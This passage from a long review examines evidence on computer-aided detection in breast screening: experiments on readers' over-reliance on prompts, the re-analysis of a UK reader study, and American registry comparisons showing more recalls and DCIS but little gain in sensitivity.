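Melina Kunar, a psychologist at the University of Warwick, has tested whether presenting the prompts differently would reduce the harm. Her participants were volunteers with no medical training, mostly students, which let her run thousands of readings in which cancer is fairly rare. Few radiologists have time for that. The researchers pasted images of a few real cancers onto healthy women's mammograms and taught the participants to recognise them. In the first of these studies, by Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), participants missed fewer cancers when a prompt was in the right place than when they had no CAD. They missed more when the prompt was in the wrong place or missing. Kunar calls this over-reliance.

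Two experiments in 2022 compared ways of timing the prompts, with 20 participants in each. Under each method, each participant judged 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer. The simulated program put a prompt on 60 of the cancers, put one in the wrong place for 20 and gave none for the other 20. It also put a false prompt on a quarter of the healthy mammograms.

In the second experiment, participants missed 29% of the cancers when they saw the prompts together with the mammogram. When they first searched and answered without prompts, then saw the prompts and answered again, they missed 21%, with no more false alarms. The FDA approved this second order. Almost all the improvement was on cancers with a misplaced prompt. Searching first made no significant difference on cancers with no prompt, where the British readers' detection had fallen most in 2004. On correctly marked cancers,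 participants missed 11% when they searched first and 6% when they saw the prompts from the start. They may have been reluctant to change their first answer.

Kunar takes these results as evidence that a first search does not become careless when CAD will follow. But her experiments compared two ways of using CAD, and neither experiment included readings without it. Searching before seeing the prompts could be better than seeing them at once and still be worse than searching with no prompts to come, which is the comparison Du-Crow and colleagues made.

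Some systems show prompts only when the reader asks for them. Hupse and colleagues (2013) found that such a system helped readers detect masses more than automatic prompts did, though in a set of mammograms with many cancers. In Kunar's first experiment, participants who had the choice looked at the prompts on only 34% of the mammograms. They missed 32% of the cancers, against 26% when the prompts appeared automatically, but raised fewer false alarms (17% against 30%). Kunar discarded about 14% of the readings in that experiment, nearly all because the participant had answered in less than a fifth of a second. Even in the second experiment, when she urged people to take their time, their first answers took about 1.3 seconds on average. Radiologists often look for longer, so these effects may not be the same size for them.

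Kunar and Watson ran three experiments, each with 40 untrained participants, to test whether it helps to warn readers that the program makes mistakes. Half the participants were told that CAD greatly helps people to find cancers, and the other half were told about its faults. In the first experiment, a mild warning that the prompts could cause you to miss a cancer if used incorrectly made no difference. In the second, participants were warned that the prompts were often wrong and told to ignore them. They missed fewer cancers when the prompt was in the wrong place, and raised fewer false alarms, than participants who had been told to use the prompts. They did not miss more of the correctly marked cancers.

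The evidence for fewer missed cancers is weak. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a real effect and no effect, favoured a real effect by less than two to one. Misses fell only when half of the mammograms contained a cancer. In the third experiment, when one in ten did, the strong warning reduced false alarms but not missed cancers. The warning didn't help with unprompted cancers in either experiment. Participants told to ignore the prompts still followed them to some extent, which suggests that people can't ignore a bright red box at will. A clinic that has paid for CAD is also unlikely to tell its radiologists not to use it.

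In their 2005 paper on CAD tools, Alberdi and colleagues had suggested showing readers the program's failures. Clinics could occasionally slip made-up cases with wrong prompts into the normal workload, often enough to remind readers of the kinds of mistake the program makes. Alberdi and colleagues also proposed teaching readers a procedure for giving a missing prompt roughly the weight it deserves, which would address the silent failures that the Warwick warnings did not.

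Newer systems may give only a verdict on the whole mammogram, without drawing a box on it. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested whether this removes the problem. Their four experiments had 152 participants in total, again people without medical training, who took part for course credit. Each participant judged 300 mammograms, 30 of them with a cancer. The message beside the image was right two-thirds of the time and said either "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely". In two experiments it appeared only when the program flagged a possible cancer. In the other two, every mammogram had a message, so some said "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

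Participants still relied too much on the program without the boxes. Overall, they missed more cancers when the program had not flagged one, and raised more false alarms when it had wrongly flagged a healthy mammogram. The difference in missed cancers was greater when the program labelled every image than when it left the ones it classified as normal unlabelled. Participants missed the fewest cancers when the program's only message was "Cancer Present".

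When the message "Cancer Likely" appeared only on suspicious images, participants missed more of the cancers that had the message than of those that did not. The researchers can't explain this. The four experiments included no readings without CAD, so we can't tell from them whether any of the messages was better than none. The comparison between no message and an explicit all-clear also matters for ECGs, because an ECG machine that finds nothing wrong usually prints "normal" at the top of the tracing.

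## The UK study of 50 film readers and its re-analysis

The 2004 experiment compared two different groups of readers. The 20 who used CAD came from an earlier British study, in which the same people read the same films with and without the prompts. A later re-analysis of the British study's data led to the claim that CAD helps weaker readers and harms the best ones.

Taylor and colleagues ran the study at five English screening centres from January 2001 to July 2002. Thirty radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians each read the mammograms of 180 women twice, once with CAD and once without, in an order randomised separately for each reader. Sixty of the women had cancer. Screening had caught 40 of the cancers, and the other 20 were interval cancers that a panel of experts judged visible on the earlier films. For both readings, the films hung on an ordinary viewer beside a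 paper printout of the digitised mammogram. In the CAD reading, the printout also showed the ImageChecker's prompts.

A reader without CAD had no prompts to wait for, so an unaided reading better represents a clinic without the software than the first half of a sequential reading does. The random order also kept memory of the films from favouring either condition.

On average, CAD made no detectable difference. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 76% to 80% both with and without CAD. For specificity, it was 81% to 86% without CAD and 81% to 87% with it. Taylor and colleagues also found no evidence that CAD affected able and less able readers differently.

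The researchers then gave the software an easier test by preferentially choosing cancers that the ImageChecker prompted. From September 2002, 35 readers read 120 new cases, including 44 cancers that a film reader had previously missed. Sensitivity rose from 78% to 81% and specificity from 86% to 87%. Neither change was statistically significant, but the confidence interval for sensitivity ran from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 6.4, so a useful benefit is possible. Without the software, the readers recalled 78% of these previously missed cancers. Either many misses in daily screening are lapses that another reader would not repeat, or people search harder when they know they are being tested.

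Taylor and colleagues thought the software brought no benefit because it gave many false prompts, it did poorly on subtle cancers, and its prompts could not help readers decide what an abnormality was. They added that readers might learn to use the prompts better with more time.

### What the average concealed

There would also have been no average effect if the readers had ignored the prompts. In a 2005 paper on CAD tools, Alberdi and colleagues re-examined the raw decisions to see whether this had happened. The 50 readers missed a cancer in 741 of 2,994 decisions without CAD and in 724 with it. If they had recalled every cancer that the program marked correctly, and lost none of those they found unaided, they would have missed 314 fewer instead of 17 fewer, and sensitivity would have risen by 10.5 percentage points instead of 0.6.

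| | Wrong decisions without CAD | Wrong decisions with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers with a correct prompt | 14.0% | 12.4% |
| Cancers without a correct prompt | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| Healthy women with no prompts | 15.5% | 9.7% |
| Healthy women with prompts | 18.9% | 20.0% |

In every row, the readers' error rate fell if the program's output favoured the right decision and rose if it favoured the wrong one. Only the change for healthy women without prompts was statistically significant on its own, with readers recalling fewer of them. But only about 21 of the 120 healthy women had no prompts, and false recalls among the rest rose almost enough to cancel this reduction.

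Alberdi and colleagues also looked at just the cancers that a reader judged differently with and without CAD. Where the program had marked the cancer, 147 decisions were better with CAD and 113 were worse. Where it had not, 73 were better and 89 were worse. If the prompts had no influence, the balance should have been the same in both cases, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The 422 changed decisions were one in seven of all cancer decisions, and most of them probably reflect readers' ordinary inconsistency.

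### Sorting the readers and the cancers

Povyakalo and colleagues asked whether the average also hid differences between readers. They first gave each cancer a difficulty, d, equal to the share of the 50 readers who missed it without CAD. The average difficulty was 0.24, and 18 of the 60 cancers had a difficulty of zero because every reader recalled them.

They then gave each reader an ability score, s:

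s = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Sensitivity and specificity both come from the reader's unaided session. The average reader recalled about 75% of the women with cancer and cleared about 82% of the healthy ones, for a score of 0.75 + 0.82 − 1 = 0.57. A perfect reader would score 1, and a reader who recalled every woman or decided by tossing a coin would score 0. The 50 readers' scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.76.

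The researchers next estimated the probability that a reader of ability s would recall a cancer of difficulty d. They fitted separate equations to the unaided and aided decisions using logistic regression, which models the log odds of a recall and so keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1. A stepwise procedure built each equation, starting with a constant and adding powers of difficulty, powers of ability and products of the two. It kept a term only if the improvement in fit exceeded a fixed penalty for added complexity. Both final equations contained products of difficulty and ability, so the effect of a cancer's difficulty depended on the reader's ability.

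The estimated effect of CAD is the gap between the two curves:

impact(d, s) = p_aided(d, s) − p_unaided(d, s)

The largest gain was for a slightly below-average reader (s = 0.51) and a fairly easy cancer (d = 0.28), where the chance of recall rose from 66% to 75%. The largest loss was for a reader with a score of 0.76 and a cancer that half the readers missed, where the chance fell from 74% to 51%. Only one reader scored above 0.75, so the second estimate applies to a single person. Povyakalo and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with equations for the chance that CAD turned a miss into a recall and the chance that it turned a recall into a miss.

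To check the equations against the raw decisions, the researchers divided the readers and the cancers at the points where the estimated effect seemed to change sign. Six readers scored 0.65 or more and 44 scored less. The 15 cancers that at least half the readers had missed counted as difficult, and the other 45 as easy.

| | Decisions | Sensitivity without CAD | Change with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
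| 44 readers, 45 easier cancers | 1,977 | 89.8% | +1.6 points (95% interval 0.3 to 2.8) |
| 44 readers, 15 harder cancers | 659 | 29.3% | not given |
| 6 best readers, 45 easier cancers | 269 | 92.2% | not given |
| 6 best readers, 15 harder cancers | 89 | 40.4% | −14.5 points (95% interval −3.4 to −25.7) |

The loss per decision is nine times the gain, but it applies to far fewer decisions. A gain of 1.6 points on 1,977 decisions is about 32 extra detections, and a loss of 14.5 points on 89 decisions is about 13 fewer, which leaves a net gain of 19 before counting the two groups in the middle rows. Readers as a whole detected 17 more cancers with CAD, so those two groups together must have lost about two detections. CAD therefore seems to have done slightly more good than harm in this set, though the net gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

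With CAD, the six best readers recalled only about 26% of the harder cancers. Their advantage over the other readers' unaided 29% had disappeared.

### Whether the best readers really lost

Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and there are good reasons to treat it that way. They chose the dividing lines after seeing where the estimated effect changed sign, so the comparison of raw sensitivities is not an independent check on the equations. The published intervals also do not account for this choice. In the 2005 paper, the same team had put the boundary between helpful and harmful effects at a difficulty of 0.6, not 0.5. The loss comes from six readers who together missed about 13 more cancers, roughly two each.

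Selecting readers on their unaided scores creates another problem, regression to the mean. A score from one session reflects both ability and luck. The six highest of the 50 scores include some good luck that will not repeat, so those six readers should do a little worse in another session even if nothing has changed, and the other 44 should do a little better. Both reported effects are in the directions this predicts.

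The table gives a rough idea of how large the effect of luck could be. Without CAD, the six best readers scored 11 points higher than the others on the harder cancers. If that gap was all luck, they should lose 11 points on another reading even without CAD, which leaves 3 or 4 points of the 14.5-point loss to explain. If half of it was luck, about 9 points remain. The published interval extends 11 points either side of the estimate, so a loss of 9 would no longer be statistically significant.

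Povyakalo and colleagues reply that the correlation between readers' ability scores and their unaided sensitivity was weak (0.25) and not statistically significant (p = 0.08), so selecting readers by ability should not have picked out those who happened to detect many cancers. This argument has some merit, because specificity counts for as much as sensitivity in the ability score, and the six readers must have cleared at least 86% of the healthy women on average, compared with 82% for all 50. But with 50 readers, a correlation that close to significance may still be real. The six also recalled 79% of the cancers unaided, compared with 75% for the others, so the selection did favour readers whose unaided session had gone well.

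The difficulty scores have the opposite bias. A cancer that many readers missed in one session should look slightly easier in the next, which would make the reported loss on harder cancers look smaller. The bias is probably small, because each cancer's score is an average over 50 readers.

In their 2008 analysis of readers' drawings, Alberdi and colleagues removed the problem by calculating ability and difficulty from both sessions together. A lucky run in either session then raises a reader's score equally and can't create a false difference between the sessions. They found that a correct prompt helped most when a less accurate reader was looking at a subtle cancer. This supports the idea that weaker readers gain from correct prompts, but this part of the analysis covered only features that the program had prompted, so it didn't test whether the best readers do worse on unprompted cancers.

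The cause of the loss is also uncertain. The natural explanation is that good readers took a missing prompt to mean there was no cancer, since the program marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 harder ones. (These add up to 41, but the same paper elsewhere counts 45 marked cancers.) Yet when Povyakalo and colleagues repeated the comparison separately for correctly marked cancers and for the rest, they found no significant effect in either group. The steepest loss in their equations, from 71% to 28%, was for the top reader on cancers that the program had marked correctly. Missing prompts can't explain that, and the most likely explanation is that the equations are unreliable at the edge of the data. The six readers' loss needs to be confirmed with a new set of readers, with the dividing lines fixed in advance.

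### Florence and the United States

A study from Tuscany seems to contradict the British result. Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, had 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms from the Florence screening programme, first without CAD and then, one to two weeks later, with printouts from a system made by CADx. All 120 women had received a negative result, but 31 of them developed cancer within two years. With CAD, sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1% and the recall rate among healthy women rose from 16.9% to 23.9%. Both changes were statistically significant.

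The researchers' counting rule explains much of the difference. The manufacturer intended CAD to add recalls and never to cancel them, so the researchers counted every recall from the unaided session as a recall in the CAD session too, whatever the radiologist decided the second time. The result could change only when a radiologist cleared a woman in the unaided session and then recalled her for a marked lesion in the CAD session. Under this rule, as in a sequential study, sensitivity could not fall, so the improvement of 17 of the 19 radiologists means little.

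Ciatto and colleagues did report what the rule left out. The program failed to mark 16 of the cancers, which accounted for 304 readings. The radiologists had reported a suspicion of cancer in 77 of these readings without CAD and in only 31 with it. If those 46 lost suspicions count, the gain of 58 detections shrinks to 12, and sensitivity rises from 32% to about 34%. Even this gain may be overstated, because the rule also ignored any recall that a radiologist withdrew on a marked cancer. However, the CAD session always came second, so some of the suspicions may have been lost because the radiologists approached the films differently the second time.

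The same readings suggest a larger loss on unmarked cancers (from 25% to 10%) than the 2 points in the British study. These radiologists had received only a short demonstration of the software, and most had never used CAD before, whereas all the British readers had received training.

In the Florence data, the radiologists' gains ranged from 0 to 29 points and did not correlate with unaided sensitivity, which does not support the idea that weaker readers gain most.

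In the American study, *Impact of computer-aided detection systems on radiologist accuracy with digital mammography* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2014), 29 radiologists read images from a large trial of digital mammography. Fourteen used a system from iCAD and 15 used a newer version of the ImageChecker. Each group had its own set of 300 cases, half of them cancers. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a reader rates a random cancer as more suspicious than a random case without cancer, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The average AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.72 with both systems, but neither change was statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.08).

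Yee (2014) reports in *CAD with digital mammo doesn't improve radiologist performance* that sensitivity rose by 2 points with each system, while specificity fell by 2 points with iCAD and by 1 with the ImageChecker. The radiologists left their rating unchanged in about 98% of cases. They rated each case without CAD just before rating it with CAD, so their unaided ratings may have the weakness of any first reading in a sequential study. The systems marked about three-quarters of the cancers and the radiologists recalled only about half, so the prompts could have added a good deal, but the radiologists did not use most of that help.

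Eight of the 29 radiologists did improve significantly. Earlier studies had suggested that CAD helps less experienced radiologists, but Cole and colleagues found no link with experience. Jung, Kang and colleagues (2014), in *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, compared seven Korean breast specialists with 13 radiology residents, who all read the same 100 mammograms with and without CAD. Sensitivity rose by about 3 points in both groups, and specificity rose among the specialists but fell among the residents, though none of the changes was significant. If anything, the specialists used the prompts better. But experience is only a rough guide to ability, and with only 30 cancers, the study could have missed a drop in sensitivity limited to the hardest ones.

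Jung's readers also finished sooner with CAD, averaging 104 minutes instead of 127. Searching the whole film before checking the prompts should take longer than reading without CAD, so some of them may have been searching less.

### How the mix of cancers changes the answer

Part of the disagreement between these studies comes from the films. CAD can't improve detection of a cancer that every reader recalls unaided, and 18 of the 60 British cancers were recalled by every reader. The second British set contained only cancers that somebody had missed, and the program had marked more of them than usual, so the prompts had more chances to help. The gain there was five times as large, though still uncertain.

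The share of cancers that the program marks also depends heavily on how the cancers were found. In the first British set, it marked 36 of the 40 screen-detected cancers and 9 of the 20 interval cancers. In an earlier test, the system used in the Florence study marked 94% of screen-detected cancers but only about half of the interval cancers.

In the first British set, CAD raised sensitivity by 1.55 points on the cancers it marked correctly and lowered it by 2.33 points on the others. If those two effects stayed the same, the overall gain would become a loss, by the formula for the net change in sensitivity, once the program correctly marked fewer than about 60% of the cancers.

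| Set of cancers | Share marked | Net change in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Gilbert and colleagues, cancers found at the screen itself | 94% | +1.3 points |
| Taylor and colleagues, first set | 75% | +0.6 points |
| Ciatto and colleagues, interval cancers | 48% | −0.5 points |
| Gilbert and colleagues, all cancers, including those found years later | 38% | −0.9 points |

These numbers are small, and the two effects behind them are uncertain. The effects also would not stay fixed, because a marked interval cancer is usually harder to see than a marked cancer from routine screening. The calculation predicts a slight loss for the Florence set, but the recount above still left a gain of about 2 points, so the mix can't be the only reason the studies disagree.

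The two rows from Gilbert and colleagues cover the same program, women and films. They differ only in whether the count includes cancers diagnosed after the screen.

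## CAD in routine breast screening

Most of the experiments described so far used small sets of films with a high proportion of cancers, and the readers knew that researchers would check their answers. From 2004, American researchers compared records of routine screening with and without CAD. These records show the software's net effect (gains on marked cancers minus losses on unmarked ones). But nobody had assigned the software at random, and the records do not show where it placed its marks.

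### One practice before and after CAD

Gur and colleagues (2004) studied 24 radiologists in an academic practice that had introduced CAD. The radiologists read 56,432 screening mammograms without CAD and 59,139 with it. They recalled 11.39% of women without CAD and 11.40% with it. Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms rose from 3.49 to 3.55, a gain of 1.7% (95% confidence interval −11% to +19%).

Those rates amount to about 200 cancers in each group, too few to detect a small benefit. The upper end of the interval is just below the 20% gain in Plano, and the 5% gain that Ko and colleagues found is well within the interval. Gur and colleagues counted recalls and detected cancers but could not calculate sensitivity or specificity, because nobody knew how many cancers the radiologists had missed.

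Seven of the radiologists had each read more than 8,000 mammograms over three years. With CAD, their recall rate fell from 11.62% to 11.05% and their cancer detection rate from 3.61 to 3.49 per 1,000. Since the rates for the whole group hardly changed, those of the other 17 must have risen. If the seven read half of the films, the others found about 7% more cancers with CAD and recalled about 11.8% of women instead of 11.2%. That fits the idea that CAD helps radiologists who read fewer films, but chance could easily have produced the pattern.

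In *Computer-aided detection of breast cancer*, an editorial on the study, Elmore and Carney pointed out that the FDA had approved CAD based on tests using old films in enriched test sets, and that those results were proving hard to match in actual screening.

### Registry studies of American clinics

In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a comparison of 43 mammography facilities in Washington, New Hampshire and Colorado. Their data covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities installed the ImageChecker during that period and used it for an average of 18 months. The data came from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network that links mammography records to cancer registries, so the researchers could count a cancer found within a year of a normal reading as a miss.

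| | 36 facilities without CAD | 7 facilities before CAD | The same 7 after CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 313,259 | 84,900 | 31,186 |
| Mammograms of women with cancer | 1,757 | 438 | 156 |
| Sensitivity | 83.7% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 89.2% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Recall rate | 11.2% | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.3 | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.70 | 4.15 | 4.20 |

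After installing CAD, the seven facilities recalled nearly a third more women and did 20% more biopsies, but found almost the same number of cancers per 1,000 mammograms. The fall in specificity was statistically significant, but the rise in sensitivity, which was calculated from only 156 cancers, was not.

Fenton and colleagues estimated that CAD led to about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer detected. They seem to have attributed the whole rise in sensitivity to CAD. The detection rates in the table differ by only 0.05 per 1,000, which would mean about 600 extra recalls per additional cancer.

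After CAD was introduced, radiologists at the seven facilities seem to have recalled women on less evidence, without getting better at telling cancer from normal tissue. The simple signal detection calculation used for the British readers in the 2004 experiment gives a d′ of about 2.1 in both periods. The radiologists could have achieved much the same result without CAD by recalling more women. In the researchers' own model, which adjusted for differences between the women, radiologists and facilities, accuracy was lower with CAD (area under the curve 0.87) than without it (0.92). However, most of the readings without CAD in that comparison came from facilities that never used it.

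The mix of cancers detected also changed. After CAD was introduced, radiologists found 12% fewer invasive cancers per 1,000 mammograms and 34% more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk duct. Neither change was statistically significant alone, but the rise in DCIS from 28% to 37% of detected cancers was. DCIS often appears as calcifications, which the software is good at marking. Finding more DCIS could mean catching cancer earlier, or finding more slow-growing disease that might have done little harm.

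The facilities that bought CAD had been recalling fewer women than the others, so some rise in recalls might have happened anyway. But their recall rate rose well above that of the other facilities, which regression to the mean would not explain. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists pan study critical of computer-aided detection* reports that most radiologists rejected the study's findings and criticised its design. Prominent radiologists still worried about colleagues misusing the software, and one said that nobody knew how common misuse was.

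Fenton, Abraham and colleagues (2011) repeated the comparison with far more data in *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*. According to The Hospitalist's *Benefit of Second "Pair of Eyes" Small*, the study covered more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women, taken at 90 facilities in seven states between 1998 and 2006. NEJM Clinician reports that 25 facilities used CAD, for an average of 27.5 months, and screened 1,013 women with cancer while using it. It also reports that specificity at these facilities fell from 91.9% to 91.4%, the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, and sensitivity did not change.

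The rise in recalls was about a sixth of the rise in the 2007 study. Radiologists may have learned to dismiss false prompts, although the effect of CAD in the 2007 data did not change measurably with months of use. The 2011 study also examined whether CAD led to earlier diagnosis. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, a later review, reports that invasive cancers found with CAD did not differ in stage, size or spread to the lymph nodes from those found without it.

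### One reader with CAD in place of two

British screening programmes have two people read each mammogram, which is expensive. The CADET II trial, which Fiona Gilbert and colleagues ran at three English centres, tested whether one reader with CAD could do the job of both. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports the results. The researchers randomly assigned 31,057 women to double reading, to a single reader with CAD, or to both, in the ratio 1:1:28. This let them compare the two methods directly on the same films for about 29,000 women.

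| | Two readers | One reader with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, of 227 | 199 (87.7%) | 198 (87.2%) |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 96.9% |
| Recall rate | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 21.1% | 18.0% |

The two procedures found almost the same number of cancers. The difference in recalls was small but statistically significant, and would mean about five more recalls for every 1,000 women screened. The procedures may still have disagreed on many cancers. If the 227 cancers are those found by at least one procedure, then each found 28 or 29 that the other missed. Both sensitivities would then also be too high, because they leave out the cancers that both procedures missed.

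The trial did not compare one reader with CAD to one reader without it. That is the important comparison in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. The researchers concluded that CAD "could improve the rate of detection" by a single reader. This is plausible if a second human reader finds several more cancers and CAD matches the second reader, but it is an inference from other studies of double reading.

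AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored* describes a later analysis of errors made by readers using CAD. The researchers had prompt data for 201 of the cancers. The single reader recalled 160 and missed 16 that the program had marked correctly. The reader also missed the other 25, which the program had apparently not marked in the right place. Two experienced radiologists looked at the size and subtlety of the cancers and the number of marks, and found no obvious pattern in the decisions. No one can say how many of the 25 the same reader would have caught without CAD.

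A large practice in Charlotte, North Carolina, made a similar comparison without randomisation. Matthew Gromet reviewed 231,221 mammograms from 2001 to 2005. Two radiologists read 112,413 of them, and one radiologist with CAD read the other 118,808, according to Imaging Technology News. Diagnostic Imaging's *Breast screening trial favors computer-aided detection* (2008) reports that CAD gave higher sensitivity than single reading but more recalls, though fewer recalls than double reading. The single reading was the first of the two readings in the double-reading group. The comparison with single reading therefore has the same weakness as a sequential study, because a radiologist who knows that a colleague will look at the same film may be more relaxed about a borderline shadow, just as one who knows that prompts will follow may be.

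### The largest American comparison

By 2015, defenders of CAD could object that the registry studies mostly covered film, which digital machines had replaced, and radiologists still getting used to the software. To answer both objections, Lehman and colleagues collected 625,625 digital screening mammograms of 323,973 women aged 40 to 89, taken between 2003 and 2009 at 66 facilities in five of the consortium's registries. Of the 271 radiologists, 82 always used CAD, 82 never did and 107 sometimes did. The registries recorded 3,159 breast cancers within a year of a screen and before the next one.

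| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Cancers | 2,520 | 639 |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Sensitivity for invasive cancer | 82.1% | 85.0% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Recall rate | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.06 | 4.10 |
| DCIS found per 1,000 mammograms | 1.19 | 0.95 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 mammograms | 0.76 | 0.62 |

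Only the difference in DCIS was statistically significant. After adjustment, the odds of finding a cancer that was present were 0.81 times as high with CAD as without it (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.10). Given a sensitivity of 87.3% without CAD, that interval runs from a loss of about seven percentage points to a gain of one. The adjusted odds ratio for the detection rate was 0.99 (0.84 to 1.15), an interval that excludes a 20% gain but not a 5% or 10% one.

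The result did not change when the researchers dropped each radiologist's first year with CAD, so inexperience with the software does not explain it. CAD also did not help in any group of women by age, breast density, menopausal status or time since the last mammogram. In a separate analysis of the 135 radiologists who had read at least one mammogram of a woman with cancer, overall accuracy was significantly lower with CAD (a partial area under the ROC curve of 0.84, against 0.88 without it).

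The difference in how recently the women had been screened doesn't seem to explain the lower sensitivity with CAD. About 73% of the women whose radiologist used CAD had had a mammogram about a year earlier, compared with 57.5% of the others. Recent screening lowers measured sensitivity because the previous screen has already found the easier cancers. In Fenton's 2007 data, sensitivity was 77% for women screened 9 to 15 months earlier and 88% for those who had waited about two years. At those rates, sensitivity would be one to two percentage points lower in the CAD group even if the software had no effect. However, Lehman and colleagues adjusted for time since the last mammogram, and the adjusted odds ratio is about the same as the one from the raw counts (0.83).

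The extra DCIS is the most consistent finding in the American records. It appeared in the 2007 study, and Lehman and colleagues note that it also appeared in the Medicare data analyzed in *Short-Term Outcomes of Screening Mammography Using Computer-Aided Detection* by Fenton, Xing and colleagues (2013). Group Health Research Institute, one of the institutions behind the Lehman study, pointed out in a 2015 press release, *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening*, that nobody had shown that finding more DCIS improves outcomes for screened women.

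### The radiologists who read both ways

In the Lehman study, 107 radiologists sometimes used CAD, and many of them worked at one site that had it and another that did not. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Their specificity was 90.7% with CAD and 89.6% without it.

This comparison addresses the main weakness of the overall figures, which is that better radiologists might happen to work at clinics without CAD. It uses conditional logistic regression to compare each radiologist only with themselves. Data from radiologists who found every cancer both with and without CAD, or who saw cancers under only one of those conditions, does not affect the estimate.

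The lower sensitivity with CAD is based on a small number of cancers. The 107 radiologists read 337,572 mammograms with CAD but only 45,990 without it. At about 5 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, the unaided readings included some 230 cancers, or about two for each radiologist. At their unaided sensitivity of 89.6%, the radiologists missed about 24 of the 230. At the 83.3% they achieved with CAD, they would have missed about 38. The difference is roughly 15 cancers spread over 107 people and seven years. The upper limit of the confidence interval was 0.97, so one more missed cancer among the unaided readings would probably have made the result statistically insignificant.

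Lehman and colleagues wrote that the finding was from a subgroup analysis and "should be interpreted with caution". They also suggested that radiologists might have used CAD preferentially for the more difficult mammograms, which would make sensitivity look worse with CAD even if the software had no effect on the reader. The typical radiologist in this group used CAD for 93% of mammograms, so the remaining 7% could easily have been unusual. The researchers adjusted the comparison for the woman's age, race or ethnicity and time since the last mammogram, but not for breast density, the registry or the year of the examination. The radiologists also recalled fewer healthy women when using CAD, so a stricter threshold for recall may explain a small part of the gap, about one of the six points by the signal detection calculation.

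In the press release, Lehman suggested that radiologists reading with CAD may be "overly dependent on the technology" and ignore suspicious areas that it hasn't marked. The paper cites the study by Taplin, Rutter and Lehman, in which radiologists were less likely to act on visible masses and other uncalcified lesions when the software left them unmarked. The registry data don't record the software's marks, so they can't be used to test this explanation.

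The formula for the net change in sensitivity gives a rough check on whether over-reliance explains the gap. Suppose the software marked 75% of the cancers and the marks never helped. For missing prompts alone to lower overall sensitivity by 6.3 points, sensitivity on the unmarked quarter would have to fall by about 25 points. That equals the loss in the 2004 City University London experiment, in which the program mostly failed. When the program worked normally, British readers lost only 2 to 5 points. If the marks did help, or the software marked more than 75% of the cancers, the loss on the unmarked cancers would have to be larger. Over-reliance may well have led the 107 radiologists to miss some cancers, but it is unlikely to explain a gap this size unless chance or a difference in the films also contributed.

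The 2-point gap in the whole sample is easier to believe. A loss of 8 points on the unmarked quarter would produce it, as would a smaller loss combined with slightly less careful searching everywhere. The gap is also well within the range of chance.

### The argument over the evidence

Meta-analyses did not settle whether CAD improves screening. In 2008 Paul Taylor, who had led the British study of 50 film readers, and Henry Potts published a meta-analysis that included ten studies of CAD. As Lehman and colleagues summarise it, those studies showed a significant increase in recalls and no significant improvement in cancer detection. The ECRI Institute, which evaluates medical technology, pooled seven studies covering 392,015 women. Its analyst Meredith Noble told DOTmed that with CAD "you do catch some cases that would have been missed" by a single radiologist. Both summaries can be true,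 because prompts can lead radiologists to find some cancers on films they had just cleared while the total number a clinic finds stays about the same.

*Radiology* printed two opposing articles back to back in October 2009. Robyn Birdwell, of Brigham and Women's Hospital, argued that the weight of the evidence favored CAD. Lehman and colleagues list her article among the sources of the claim that CAD improves sensitivity by 20%. According to Health Imaging's *Breast CAD Sharpens Mammo Practice*, she also acknowledged drawbacks, including the annoyance of dismissing so many marks and the question of whether a "barrage" of false ones interferes with seeing. Liane Philpotts asked in the title of her article whether CAD can harm interpretation.

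Birdwell had run one of the sequential studies, and CAD looks best in studies of that design. Answering Philpotts's question requires a different kind of evidence, which by 2009 consisted of the experiments on unprompted cancers and the first registry comparisons.

Defenders of CAD could also blame the way radiologists used it. Stamatia Destounis, a mammographer in Rochester, New York, said in AuntMinnie's *Ignoring breast CAD detections cuts sensitivity* that novices believe the marks and "run with them", while experts have usually made up their minds about a lesion before they turn the software on. The software may therefore work well while radiologists lose part of its benefit, but screening results depend on both, and the registries measured their combined performance.

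Robert Nishikawa made a more technical objection, arguing in 2011 that most studies of whether CAD finds more cancers were invalid. He had already questioned the first readings in the Plano study, which made CAD look good. AuntMinnie's *CARS flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies* (2011) reports his view that well-run studies show a modest rise in both sensitivity and recalls. He also said that nobody should use CAD to increase the number of cancers found, because at most it can find them at an earlier stage. In *Methods for Evaluating the Effectiveness of Screening Mammography Are Not Necessarily Valid* (2012), Nishikawa objected more generally that measures designed to evaluate screening itself may not suit an aid for people who already do the screening.

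### Why sequential studies and registries disagree

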